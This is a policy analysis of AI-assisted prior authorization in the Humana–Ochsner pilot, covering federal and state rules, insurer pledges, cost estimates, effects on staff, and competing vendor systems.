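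WISeR had this safeguard from the beginning, and its patients still waited for weeks. The rule specifies who may deny a request but doesn't limit how long the reviewer can take to decide. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a week and its software immediately approves 700. Reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the other 300, which takes 100 hours. If the insurer pays for only 90 hours of review, 30 requests are left over every week. After 10 weeks, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one that the software doesn't approve will wait more than a week.

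The insurer could still report a median decision time of zero, since the software answers most requests immediately. Humana's one-business-day target protects patients better, because an insurer with this queue would miss it by a wide margin. But the target covers only complete requests, so if an AI tool labels a request incomplete too readily, the patient's wait doesn't count against the target.

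The safeguard also depends on how carefully the reviewer reads each case. A 2023 ProPublica investigation, cited by KFF Health News, found that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case over two months. Cigna responded that the process did not use AI or apply to prior authorization, and that it helped speed up payments for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. The case still shows that a physician can sign off on a decision after almost no reading.

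AI could make this worse by giving reviewers a conclusion before they have seen the evidence. In the earlier example, the software held back 141 of 1,000 patients who met all five criteria. If reviewers confirmed its suggestion without reading the record in 30% of those cases, clinicians would sign about 42 wrong denials. An insurer could measure the problem by occasionally giving reviewers an old request with a deliberately wrong suggestion and counting how often they correct it. Hiding the suggestion until the reviewer has read the record would help, though it would reduce the time saved.

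A loosely worded promise might not cover partial approvals. If a doctor requests 20 days of rehabilitation and the software grants 10, an insurer might count that as an approval, even though the patient has lost half the requested care. A person should have to make that decision too, because reducing coverage is an adverse determination.

The safeguard does not cover wrong approvals, because no one has to review a request that the software approves. In the test by Seo and colleagues, wrong approvals were the models' most common error when information was missing. Humana would pay for the resulting care, so it has good reason to look for these mistakes and to make the software more cautious when it finds them. More requests would then go to human reviewers, and unless Humana hired more reviewers, patients who meet the criteria would wait longer.

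## What do the law and the insurers' own pledges require?

Federal CMS rules already require human review before Humana's Medicare Advantage plans deny a request on medical grounds, whether the request arrives by fax or through an AI tool. A separate CMS rule sets deadlines and requires insurers to have new APIs by January 1, 2027. Some states have stricter laws on AI, but these mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage.

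### When must a person review a denial?

A physician or other appropriate health care professional must review a request before a Medicare Advantage plan can deny it as not medically necessary. The regulation, reproduced on FindLaw, applies to "partially or fully adverse" decisions, so the review is also required when a plan, on medical grounds, approves fewer days of rehabilitation than requested.

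The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. In 2023, CMS added that the reviewer's expertise must be "appropriate for the service at issue", according to ICD10monitor's *The Crux of Criteria*. Under this wording, the reviewer doesn't have to be a physician or share the specialty of the doctor who ordered the care, so an orthopedic surgeon's request for a knee replacement could go to someone who has never performed one.

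The regulation also sets no minimum time for the review, and it doesn't stop the reviewer from seeing the software's recommendation first, so it offers little protection against reviewers signing denials without reading them.

Under the same regulation, a plan's failure to decide on a request in time counts as a decision if the delay would harm the patient's health, so the patient can appeal without waiting for a formal denial.

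### Which criteria can the software apply?

A Medicare Advantage plan must first apply Medicare's own coverage criteria. eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the online text of the regulation as of July 2026, lists these criteria as national coverage policies, the general conditions in Medicare law, and the written policies of the contractors that process Medicare claims in each area. A plan can write its own criteria only where these do not settle a question. It must base its criteria on widely used treatment guidelines or strong clinical research, and publish them with the evidence and its reasoning.

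In the invented knee case, Humana could require 12 weeks of physical therapy if Medicare's policy for the area did. If the policy left the question open, Humana could add the requirement only if published evidence supported it. If the policy fully settled the question without requiring therapy, Humana could not deny the surgery for lack of therapy, even if an AI tool had counted the weeks accurately.

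The plan must also consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In the version of the case where the patient stopped therapy after four weeks because of severe pain, the regulation doesn't guarantee her an exception, but Humana would have to consider the surgeon's explanation. Software that only compared four weeks with 12 would not have done that.

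CMS explained how these rules apply to AI in a February 2024 memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. Plans may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions but remain responsible for following the rules. An algorithm that decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the individual patient's circumstances does not comply.

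The memo covers the kind of prediction at issue in the lawsuit over nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need rehabilitation, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer meet the requirements for that level of care. A plan also can't deny a hospital admission based on AI alone.

The memo also bars plans from using AI to change their coverage criteria over time. A model that learned from past denials and gradually became stricter than the published criteria could violate this rule. CMS told insurers to make sure, before using a tool, that it does not introduce or worsen bias, though the memo doesn't specify a test.

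The memo interprets existing regulations whose relevant text does not mention AI. CMS proposed separate regulations on AI in Medicare Advantage in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025. The older requirements still apply, and a badly designed AI tool would violate most of them, but there is no federal standard for how accurate such a tool must be.

The law firm Manatt concluded in *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* that plans "cannot fully delegate the process to AI". This is right for denials on medical grounds but too broad if it includes approvals, because the review requirement applies only to adverse decisions.

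| Decision on a Medicare Advantage request | Can software make it alone? |
|---|---|
| Approve everything the doctor requested | Yes, if it applies the coverage criteria correctly |
| Ask for more records | Yes |
| Deny or reduce care as not medically necessary | No, a qualified clinician must review the case first |
| End rehabilitation because of a predicted recovery date | No, the plan must reassess the patient |
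| Deny for a nonmedical reason, such as a doctor outside the plan's network | Probably, because the review requirement covers only medical necessity |

A denial for a missing therapy note is harder to classify. An insurer might treat it as a paperwork problem that software can handle. But if the insurer means that the records don't show the patient needs the surgery, it is judging medical necessity, and a clinician should review the denial.

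Touchless approvals are therefore legal, but they carry a risk for Humana. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage rules have barred a plan that approved care in advance from later refusing to pay because the care wasn't medically necessary, unless there is good cause to reopen the decision or evidence of fraud. If Humana's software wrongly approves a knee replacement, Humana will usually have to pay for it.

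### Deadlines, reasons and published figures

The main federal rule on the prior authorization process itself is the CMS Interoperability and Prior Authorization final rule (CMS-0057-F). It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, and plans sold to individuals on the federal insurance marketplace (CMS, 2024), but not insurance that people get through an employer.

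Since January 1, 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven calendar days. Humana's target of one business day applies only to complete electronic requests. The legal deadlines also cover faxes, and they give some protection to a patient whose request is missing a page, because a plan can extend them only in limited circumstances.

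Insurers must also give a specific reason for each denial, however the request was submitted. For Ochsner, "no record of physical therapy in the past year" would be much more useful than "not medically necessary", because staff would know which record to look for. An AI tool that tracks which criterion a patient didn't meet could make these reasons easier to write. If the tool produced only an overall recommendation, it would be harder to tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

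The rule also requires insurers to publish figures on their prior authorizations every year, with the first set due by March 31, 2026. Humana publishes its approval and denial rates because of this requirement. Medicare Advantage insurers report figures for each contract, and these don't separate decisions that involved AI from the rest.

### What changes on January 1, 2027?

By that date, insurers covered by the rule must have an API that shows which services need approval and what documentation they require. The API must also accept requests for approval and return an approval, a denial with a reason, or a request for more information. The rule does not require AI or an instant decision, so an insurer could receive a request through the API in seconds and still take the full seven days to decide it.

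The 2024 rule requires the FHIR standard for the three exchanges but only recommends HL7's Da Vinci guides, which build on it. Insurers can therefore comply with systems that work somewhat differently, and Ochsner might have to adapt its software for some of them.

The rule excludes drugs, so it does not cover Ochsner's work with Latent Health. The exclusions of drugs and employer insurance help explain why Amy Trainor expected the new requirements to cover only 50% to 60% of Ochsner's prior authorizations at first.

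CMS has kept the main dates. Its page about the rule, last updated on August 31, 2026, still listed January 2026 and January 2027. But many insurers look unlikely to be ready. In *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, Heath (2026) reported in November that a survey by the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, an industry group, found only one in 10 completely ready. Most were struggling to connect their computer systems and adapt their work.

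Humana is probably ahead of most insurers, since it already runs all three exchanges with athenahealth, but it may not be ready for every hospital. Because of the wider delays, Ochsner staff may have to keep using faxes and web portals for other insurers well into 2027, even if the Humana pilot works.

CMS (2026) proposed extending the rule in April 2026 but appears not to have finalized the changes. From October 1, 2027, the APIs would also include drugs covered under a plan's medical benefit, such as many infused drugs. The Da Vinci guides for the three exchanges would become mandatory on the same date, though insurers could at first use either the currently recommended versions or newer ones.

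The proposal would also require insurers to publish the number of requests behind certain percentages, so readers could tell whether a 95% approval rate came from 200 requests or 2 million. Insurers would have to report to CMS how much hospitals and doctors use the APIs. Even then, CMS would need other data to judge whether AI had made decisions more accurate.

### What happens if Humana breaks the rules?

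CMS enforces the federal rules on Medicare Advantage and can end a plan's contract or refuse to renew it under the procedures in eCFR's *Medicare Contract Determinations and Appeals*. It can also impose fines, which plans can contest under eCFR's *Appeal procedures for Civil Money Penalties*. Ending a large contract would force many members to find other coverage, so a fine or an order to fix the problem is more realistic for most violations.

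CMS has to find a violation before it can enforce the rules. A missed deadline shows up in the insurer's records, and a missing API is easy to detect. It is much harder to show that a reviewer relied too heavily on an AI suggestion, because the denial may look the same either way. CMS would need to see what the software recommended, what the reviewer opened and how long they spent on the case.

Patients can appeal a denial, but few do, as the Medicare Advantage figures show. A successful appeal also corrects only one decision. If one software error caused 500 denials and one patient won an appeal, the other 499 would still need to appeal unless Humana or CMS investigated the cause.

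### Do state limits on AI apply?

California and Texas have both passed laws on AI in coverage decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or other qualified health professional to make decisions about medical necessity. An insurer's AI can't deny, delay or change care on those grounds. The law also requires AI tools to consider the individual patient's circumstances, much as CMS's memo does. State regulators enforce the law.

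Texas's SB 815, in effect since September 2025, may go further. It prohibits the companies and staff who review requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Under a strict reading, a reviewer might not be able to base a denial on an AI recommendation, even after checking the record. The law still allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection, and the state insurance commissioner can inspect how insurers use it.

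Louisiana did not enact such limits in 2024 or 2025. Even if it has since, they would probably have little effect on this pilot, because federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans "supersede any State law or regulation" except laws on licensing and on whether an insurer has enough money to pay its claims. Under this rule, called preemption, a Humana Medicare Advantage member in Texas can't count on the protection of SB 815.

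Preemption has limits, and courts disagree about some of them. In February 2025, in a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the state-law claims as preempted but allowed claims that the company had broken its own agreement with members. The plan documents described clinical staff and physicians making the decisions, and the members alleged that UnitedHealth had used an algorithm instead.

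If other courts follow this reasoning, Humana's plan documents could matter more than a state AI law, because a member might be able to enforce a written promise that a physician will make each denial. But the ruling only let the claims proceed and didn't decide whether UnitedHealth had broken its promise.

State law could still matter in two other ways. Humana manages Medicaid plans for several states, and the Medicare law doesn't exempt those plans from state rules. A state could also regulate how hospitals use AI. Since the pilot's AI works within Ochsner's systems, such a law might apply to Ochsner's part of the pilot even when the patient has Medicare Advantage.

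### The bill in Congress

The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act would write electronic prior authorization for Medicare Advantage into federal law. The House passed an earlier version in 2022, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost about $16 billion over 10 years, and the Senate did not vote on it. Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in 2025.

The bill was still pending in December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

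CMS-0057-F already does much of what the bill was meant to do, and the rule's January 2027 deadline would stand even if the bill failed. But CMS can change its rule through the normal regulatory process, while undoing a law would take another act of Congress. The bill would also require more reporting by plans and support faster decisions for services they routinely approve. It would do less about the main risk from AI, a wrong denial that a reviewer signs without checking.

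### What did the insurers promise?

In June 2025, about 60 insurers, including Humana, promised to reduce their prior authorization requirements and decide the remaining requests faster. They also promised to honor existing approvals for 90 days when a patient switches to them during treatment, and to have medical professionals review every denial made for clinical reasons. The law already requires most of that medical review for Medicare Advantage. The promise adds more for people with employer insurance, because CMS-0057-F and the Medicare rules don't cover them.

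The insurers' most ambitious pledge is to answer at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time in 2027, provided that the request includes all the necessary documentation. The target leaves out faxes, incomplete requests and denials, so insurers could meet it while answering fewer than 80% of all requests in real time.

Suppose Ochsner sends Humana 100 requests, of which 30 are electronic, the share that Trainor reported. If all 30 are complete and Humana approves 92% of them, close to the Medicare Advantage average, it will approve about 28. Humana could meet the 80% target by approving about 22 of those in real time. It could take days to answer the other 78 requests and still keep its promise.

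The promise would be much more valuable if Ochsner sent more requests electronically. If it sent 80 of the 100 that way, the same calculation would give about 59 real-time approvals. The pilot could help Humana reach its target by making requests more complete, but incomplete requests don't count against the target. Humana could therefore meet it without solving the problem of incomplete requests, which takes up much of the hospital staff's time.

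AHIP's main evidence of progress so far is the 11% cut in prior authorizations it announced in spring 2026. The cut is meaningful if the count is right, but the count comes from the insurers' own trade group, and the pledge set no overall target for reductions. Nobody can judge the 80% promise until insurers report results for 2027.

Breaking the pledge carries no legal penalty in itself. AHIP promised to report on progress, and federal officials warned that they could regulate if insurers did not follow through. That threat gives insurers a reason to act, but a patient whose approval takes four days can't appeal on the grounds that Humana missed an industry target.

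### What does Ochsner have to do?

Hospitals have a much smaller legal duty than insurers. For 2027, a hospital in Medicare's program for electronic records must report that it used an insurer's API, with data from its EHR, to request approval for at least one medical service, or claim an exemption if one applies. Medicare reduces payments to hospitals that fail the program's requirements. Because one qualifying request is enough for this measure, Ochsner could meet it and still send its other requests by fax.

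Ochsner has volunteered to do more. In May 2026, CMS (2026) announced the Electronic Prior Authorization Acceleration initiative with 29 health care organizations as early adopters. Quartz (2026) listed Ochsner and Epic among them, working with insurers that made the 2025 pledge. The American Hospital Association (2026) also linked the initiative to that pledge.

The participants are building electronic prior authorization into their own systems and fixing problems in the handoffs between organizations, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofits that care for older people. This work is useful preparation for the pilot, since an AI tool that selects the right therapy note doesn't help much if the note never reaches Humana's reviewer. But the initiative is about electronic exchange, so Ochsner's participation doesn't mean CMS has tested or approved the pilot's AI.

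The public descriptions of the initiative don't mention a penalty for organizations that fall behind. CMS can publicize early adopters and help them solve technical problems, but Ochsner's incentive to go beyond one electronic request in 2027 comes mainly from the staff time it hopes to save.

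## What would insurers, hospitals and staff gain or lose if this spreads?

A hospital that joined Humana's system could expect to save a modest amount of staff time, and might gain more from procedures that would otherwise not have gone ahead. Humana would pay for those procedures, so it would gain only if it saved more on reviews than it spent on the extra procedures.

### What does one request cost?

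In CAQH's latest report, a manual transaction costs a medical provider about $8 on average and an electronic one about $3. These averages cover every kind of insurance paperwork, from eligibility checks to claims. CAQH gives the separate costs for prior authorization only to subscribers, and its public report gives no cost per transaction for insurers. CAQH estimates that the country could save $461 million by moving the remaining manual prior authorizations to the electronic standard, about 2.5% of the $18.7 billion it thinks the medical industry could still save by automating paperwork.

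*Administrative AI* (2026) gives higher costs than CAQH does. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, wrote the report after a closed workshop with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. It cites a 2024 study by Sahni and colleagues, which estimated that each round of a request costs the provider $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. These estimates probably include more of the clinical review, whereas CAQH counted only the labor of conducting the transaction.

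The next table calculates the yearly saving for a hypothetical hospital that sends 100,000 requests. The 45% manual share comes from AHIP's survey, and the 15 minutes saved per request comes from CAQH. The other inputs are assumptions: staff cost $30 an hour including benefits, AI saves five minutes of chart searching per request, and the software costs $3 per request.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly amount |
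|---|---|---|
| Electronic exchange replaces fax and phone | 45,000 requests × 15 minutes × $30 an hour | $337,500 saved |
| AI finds the evidence in the chart | 100,000 requests × 5 minutes × $30 an hour | $250,000 saved |
| Software | 100,000 requests × $3 | $300,000 spent |
| Net saving | | $287,500 |

More than half of the gross saving comes from electronic exchange. The AI saves money only if it costs less than $2.50 per request, the value of the five minutes of staff time it saves. At $3 for the whole package, the AI is close to breaking even, and a tool that saved 10 minutes would be much easier to justify.

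The hospital also saves money only if it spends less on staff. In the example, automation frees about 19,600 hours a year, roughly the work of 10 full-time employees. If all 10 stay and do other useful work, patients may benefit, but the hospital has spent $300,000 and its payroll is the same.

Extra procedures could affect the hospital's finances more. If easier approval kept staff or patients from abandoning one request in every 200, 500 more patients would get care. At an average of $1,000 each, a figure invented for illustration, insurers and patients would pay the hospital $500,000 more, though the hospital would have to pay for providing the care.

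Estimates for insurers are much larger. Roy and S K reported for Reuters that the consulting firm McKinsey thinks AI could save insurers $970 million for every $10 billion in revenue, through claims management, prior authorization and guiding clinical care. Applied to Humana's 2025 revenue, that would be about $12.6 billion a year, more than 10 times its profit. Humana spent about 90% of its premiums on medical care, leaving about 10% for administration and profit. Most of a saving of 9.7% of revenue would therefore have to come from paying for less care or cheaper care, rather than from cheaper paperwork.

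### How can paperwork save money?

Economists argue that the form-filling doctors hate is a useful hurdle, or "ordeal", because it filters out some low-value requests before the insurer sees them. A doctor will spend 20 minutes requesting a drug she is sure a patient needs, but may choose something else if she thinks the drug might help only a little. The filter works badly if patients miss out because their doctors are overworked rather than because they have the least to gain.

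The best evidence comes from *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024), which studied Medicare drug coverage from 2007 to 2015 among low-income patients whose drug plan had left the market or become too expensive for their subsidy. Medicare assigned these patients to a new plan at random unless they chose one themselves, and 91% stayed in their assigned plan. Some plans required approval for a given drug, while others covered it without approval. The patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs under any plan, so price could not explain the differences in use between plans.

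Requiring approval for a drug reduced the number of people using it by 26.9%. About half of the patients deterred took another drug of the same type, and the other half took none. Together, the approval requirements cut drug spending by $96 per person per year, or 3.6%, but added about $10 in paperwork costs.

The $96 comes from a model fitted to patients' real drug use, but the researchers had no data on the paperwork. They assumed that each request cost both sides together $22.48, based mostly on an old CAQH survey, and that insurers rejected 4% of requests. At the $60 to $80 per round that PHTI cites, the same calculation gives a paperwork cost of about $26 to $35 per person. That is still well below $96, so the conclusion that these requirements saved money looks solid.

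#### Denials or deterrence?

The study's numbers also suggest that most of the drop in use came from requests that doctors never made. Of 100 patients who would have taken a drug without the requirement, about 73 still took it. If insurers rejected 4% of requests, doctors made about 76 and insurers rejected three, which leaves 24 patients for whom no request was made. Even at a rejection rate of 15%, the highest the researchers considered, doctors made no request for 14 of the 27 patients who didn't take the drug.

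A requirement with a 96% approval rate can therefore still cut use by a quarter.

How much Humana could lose depends on why those 24 patients went without. If it was because the form was a nuisance, an AI tool that fills it in would help some of them get care. If their doctors didn't ask because they expected a denial, the tool would change little, since the criteria would be the same. Brot and colleagues cite a study of physical therapy in which the benefit came mostly from the insurer's monitoring rather than the hassle. If that holds more widely, insurers could make requests nearly effortless and keep much of the saving.

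#### Was the lost care worth having?

The researchers weigh the requirement with a simple sum:

Net benefit = cost of the drugs avoided − value of those drugs to the patients who lost them − paperwork for the patients who still got them

The first and last terms are $96 and $10. The middle term is uncertain because it depends on which patients the requirement deterred. If it deterred only those who valued the drugs least, they lost about $56 of value per person per year, and the net benefit is about $30. If it deterred patients at random, they lost about $207, for a net loss of about $120. Drugs also cost less to make than insurers pay for them, so the gain to society would be smaller than these figures.

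The effects on health were too uncertain to settle the question, with estimates ranging from a 20% decrease in deaths to a 14% increase. Reassuringly, the requirements deterred use of drugs with well-established benefits, such as those for diabetes and heart disease, less than use of other drugs. However, they deterred relatively more use among older and non-white patients.

Many patients may have dropped out by accident. An industry survey that the study cites found that 83% of drug requests began only after the patient encountered the requirement, typically at the pharmacy. Some patients then never went back to their doctor. Software that starts the request when the doctor writes the order would help these patients, and there is little reason to think their care was less valuable than anyone else's.

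The study covers drugs, low-income patients and a period when most practices sent forms by fax, so its finding that the requirement deters 27% of patients may not hold for knee replacements. A surgeon who expects to earn thousands of dollars from an operation has a stronger reason to finish the form than a doctor who can prescribe a similar drug instead.

### What happens if requests become almost free?

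Making requests easier to submit could change how much care doctors order and how often insurers require approval. There is little evidence for either effect, and none of it comes from the pilot.

| Possible result | Why it could happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors request more care | The effort no longer deters them | Indirect, from the drug study and from AI in billing |
| Insurers require approval for more services | Each review costs them less | One federal trial, WISeR, but private insurers report cuts |
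| Insurers drop requirements | Almost every request passes | Real cuts, but no evidence that AI caused them |

#### More care requested

Participants at the PHTI workshop worried that AI-written justifications would raise approval rates and spending. They had seen something similar in billing at one health system. After it began using AI to write up patient visits, its doctors billed 5% more visits at the highest level of complexity and 7% more at the level below, which brought in an average of $1,004 more per provider per month. The better notes may have been accurate, and bills are different from approvals, but the example shows that hospitals can turn better documentation into revenue.

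A well-designed tool could also lead doctors to request less care. PHTI gives the example of a doctor who orders 18 physical therapy sessions when the guideline supports 12. The software could offer immediate approval for 12 and explain what the doctor would need to show for the rest. Many doctors would probably take the 12. That would save time, but some patients who needed 18 sessions would get fewer, and the insurer would record no denial.

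#### More requirements, or fewer

When each review is expensive, an insurer has little reason to check cheap and common services. Brot and colleagues simulated requiring approval for every drug that didn't already need it, and found that the extra paperwork would cost more than the requirements saved. About 91% of the patients deterred from those drugs would have taken no drug of that type. If AI cut the cost of a request to a few cents, the financial objection would mostly disappear, but the harm to those patients would remain.

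WISeR introduced new requirements together with AI, but CMS chose the services because it suspected waste, so the trial doesn't show that cheap reviews caused the expansion. Meanwhile, Humana and other private insurers have been cutting their requirements under pressure from doctors and federal officials.

Insurers could keep cutting prior authorization requirements if the software approves nearly every request. But the drug study gives them a reason to hesitate, because a high approval rate doesn't show how many requests a requirement deters. They would learn more by dropping a requirement for a random group of doctors and seeing whether use of the treatment rises.

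Some critics want to ban prior authorization. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New Economic Liberties Report Calls for Federal and State Bans* (2026) puts its cost at $32.7 billion a year. Brot and colleagues found that removing the requirements for drugs would add about $10 of spending for every $1 saved on paperwork, so for drugs at least, the case for a ban would need to rest on the value of the care that patients regain. Participants at the PHTI workshop suggested two less drastic options: reviewing care after it is delivered but before payment, or letting hospitals skip the review if they accept a lower price.

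### What would happen to the people who do this work?

Hospital clerks and authorization specialists do most of the routine prior authorization work, while nurses and pharmacists find the clinical evidence. Insurers employ clerks, nurses and physicians, or pay outside firms to do much of the reviewing.

Routine jobs are the most at risk. Software that finds the therapy note and submits the request does a large part of a prior authorization specialist's daily work. Insurers' clerks lose work as faxes disappear, even without AI. Physicians who review denials have more protection in Medicare Advantage, because federal rules require a clinician to review a request before the insurer denies it on medical grounds.

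Electronic tools had not made dedicated prior authorization staff less common by the end of 2025. In the AMA's 2017 survey, which Brot and colleagues cite, 34% of physicians had at least one employee who worked only on prior authorization, compared with 40% in the latest edition. The comparison is rough, and few practices had AI tools in 2025, so it is weak evidence of how a widely used AI system would affect staffing.

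Staff at Ochsner's specialty pharmacy took on more tasks with patients even as drug requests nearly doubled. Latent Health's software may have prevented new hiring there without eliminating any existing jobs, but the published figures can't confirm this.

Humata, Optum and athenahealth have published their results in hours, requests or "manual touches", which can't be converted directly into jobs. The invented hospital, for example, saves work equal to 10 full-time positions. If it has 50 authorization staff and 10 leave in a normal year, it could make the whole saving within 12 months by not replacing them. No one would lose a job, but 10 people who might have been hired would have to look elsewhere. Neither Humana nor Ochsner has tied job cuts to the pilot in the available accounts.

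If software handles the simple requests, staff would spend their days on incomplete records, unusual patients and arguments with insurers. This work takes more skill and may deserve better pay, but it is also more tiring, and new employees could no longer learn the job on easy cases. Hospitals would need people to check samples of the AI's answers and maintain the connections. Expertise in maintaining them is scarce. In CAQH's *FHIR + Interoperability* (2025), 46% of medical providers named limited knowledge of FHIR as a top obstacle.

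### What decides whether other hospitals join?

Humana reports interest from other health systems, but those hospitals will use the automated system only if it fits what they already have. Ochsner is an unusually easy first customer because, according to TechTarget, it uses Epic, has worked with Humana on electronic authorization since 2021, and has invested in the process for the past four years.

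#### The electronic health record

Doctors and staff place orders in the EHR, so a tool outside it adds a step. PHTI notes that EHR companies control most of the workflows for checking a patient's coverage and matching requests to an insurer's rules. A hospital generally has to either wait until its EHR company supports a connection or pay for a workaround.

Humana can reach a large number of doctors through its existing links with Epic and athenahealth. But it is unclear from the available accounts whether the pilot's AI would work outside Epic. If the AI relies on Epic's tools, a hospital with a different electronic health record system might get the electronic exchange without the AI.

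#### Agreement with each insurer

If the system handles only Humana's requests, and those make up 15% of the total at the invented hospital, the gross saving falls from $587,500 to about $88,000 a year. A single project to connect and test the software could easily cost more than that. The pilot's design therefore best suits hospitals that treat many Humana members, unless other insurers adopt it too.

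Other insurers' rules also overlap very little. A study cited by PHTI looked at four large insurers and found that only 3% of the codes that needed approval from at least one of them needed it from all four. One investor at the workshop complained that the federal standards cover how insurers exchange information but not their medical criteria.

The federal API deadline in January 2027 should make the connections easier, but it doesn't cover employers' plans. LaPointe (2026), in *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*, reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers had agreed to reform prior authorization in the health plans they fund themselves. These plans cover millions of people. If the companies follow through, insurers that run such plans will have another reason to invest.

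#### Outside reviewers, budgets and trust

Even when a hospital is connected to an insurer, it may still have to fax its requests for scans to the outside firm that reviews them. Ochsner's Amy Trainor expects the federal requirements to bring these firms onto the same standard.

Small hospitals will find all of this harder because they have fewer technical staff. Each connection also saves them less because they send fewer requests. If the system spreads without them, they could wait longer than large hospitals for approval of the same scan. For example, Humana's one-day target doesn't cover a rural clinic that still faxes its requests.

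Trust may matter as much as the software. Hospitals and insurers mostly meet to negotiate prices, and Trainor said "there was a lot of misunderstanding of what our goals were." She says the federal acceleration initiative has helped, partly because its members can find each other on a shared Slack channel and fix problems quickly. A hospital considering Humana's system would also want to know whether Humana can use the records for other purposes, such as disputing bills. A clear contract could settle this, but the pilot's terms are not public.

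### What could a hospital use instead?

A hospital can already buy similar software from suppliers that aim to work with many insurers.

| System | Who it connects | Starting point | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humana and Ochsner | One insurer and one health system | Not disclosed | None |
| Optum | Separate products for hospitals and insurers | Hospital product live since January 2026 | Company figures, with no described comparison |
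| Humata, bought by R1 | Hospitals and several insurers | Scans and other radiology at Allegheny | Humata's own figures |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts and Tufts Medicine | One insurer and one health system, through a regional exchange | Outpatient scans such as MRIs | None |

Optum sells prior authorization software to both hospitals and insurers. Its hospital product, Digital Auth Complete, works inside the EHR, and Allina Health in Minneapolis was due to be one of the first users. Its product for insurers, InterQual Auth Accelerator, began trials with two large health plans in late 2025, Becker's Payer Issues reported. Optum also owns the InterQual criteria that the second product applies, which should make it easier to turn the rules into software. But Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns Humana's largest competitor, and some hospitals may not want a company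 whose parent owns an insurer to prepare their requests.

Optum built its hospital product with Humata, which R1 has since bought, so the product may now depend on a company owned by a rival. R1 plans to add Humata's technology to its own billing platform, according to Hughes. R1's customers could then get authorization and billing from one supplier, which is convenient, but a hospital that relies on R1 for both would find it harder to leave.

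The Massachusetts project looks most like the Humana pilot. Pennic (2026) reported in *Blue Cross MA and Tufts Medicine Partner with Humata Health and NEHEN* that Tufts will use Humata's AI to match patients' records with Blue Cross's criteria when a doctor places an order. The partners want answers in minutes instead of days. The requests will travel through NEHEN, a health data exchange for New England, so other hospitals and insurers in the region might be able to join without building a separate link between each hospital and each insurer.

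Blue Cross and Tufts are also creating a health plan centered on Tufts' hospitals, which Blue Cross will try on its own employees first. This partnership gives both sides a reason to keep approvals quick, but it may make the project harder to copy elsewhere.

A hospital that deals with dozens of insurers would probably get more from an independent supplier such as Humata than from a system built around Humana. But Humana has the advantage of making its own authorization decisions, so it can have its exact requirements built into the software and agree to accept the answers. An independent supplier has to persuade each insurer to do both.

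### Will hospitals and insurers fight each other with AI?

Several participants at the PHTI workshop reported "bot wars", in which hospital and insurer software automatically message each other and multiply the work on each request. One health care provider said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." Christina Silcox of the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy told Reuters that no one would win a contest between bots.

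Such exchanges could wipe out the savings. If AI halves the cost of each round but doubles the number of rounds, the two sides spend as much on them as before, and both also have to pay for the software. The patient may wait longer too.

It is unclear how common this is, because the workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous and PHTI published no count of messages or rounds. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) and TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* both covered the problem, but they are not separate evidence because both reported on the same PHTI publication. PHTI concludes more cautiously that AI may cut costs for individual organizations but has not reduced them for the system as a whole. It also says it is too soon to know whether each organization's savings exceed the price of the tools.

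A shared system should prevent the most wasteful exchanges. If Ochsner's software can check which facts Humana requires, Ochsner can send those facts instead of 60 pages of records, and Humana won't need to ask for a note it already has. In a test of a shared system for drug requests at Cleveland Clinic, Optum reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. These are Optum's own figures, and drug requests are among the easiest to automate, but the results suggest that sharing requirements can reduce these exchanges.

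Humana and Ochsner still have different interests when they share software. When a patient has stopped therapy early because of pain, Ochsner still wants the surgery approved and Humana still has to pay for it. Someone has to decide how the software handles such cases and set the confidence level required for approval. Ochsner gives up some of its ability to argue if Humana controls those settings, while Humana will want to audit the results if Ochsner does.

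A shared model could also remove a useful check. When the insurer and hospital use separate systems, the results sometimes differ because one system has misread the record, and a person then reviews the request. If both rely on the same reading, a mistake about which knee had therapy will look correct to both. Random checks by a nurse or a second model would reduce this risk.

The agreement would cover only requests between these two organizations. Ochsner would still face other insurers' software, and Humana would still receive requests from hospitals with their own AI. Even if the two might agree within seconds that a patient should have a knee replacement, they could still spend months disputing the bill. PHTI reports that insurers have begun using algorithms to lower payments for visits that hospitals code as complex, in response to hospitals' use of AI to document those visits.
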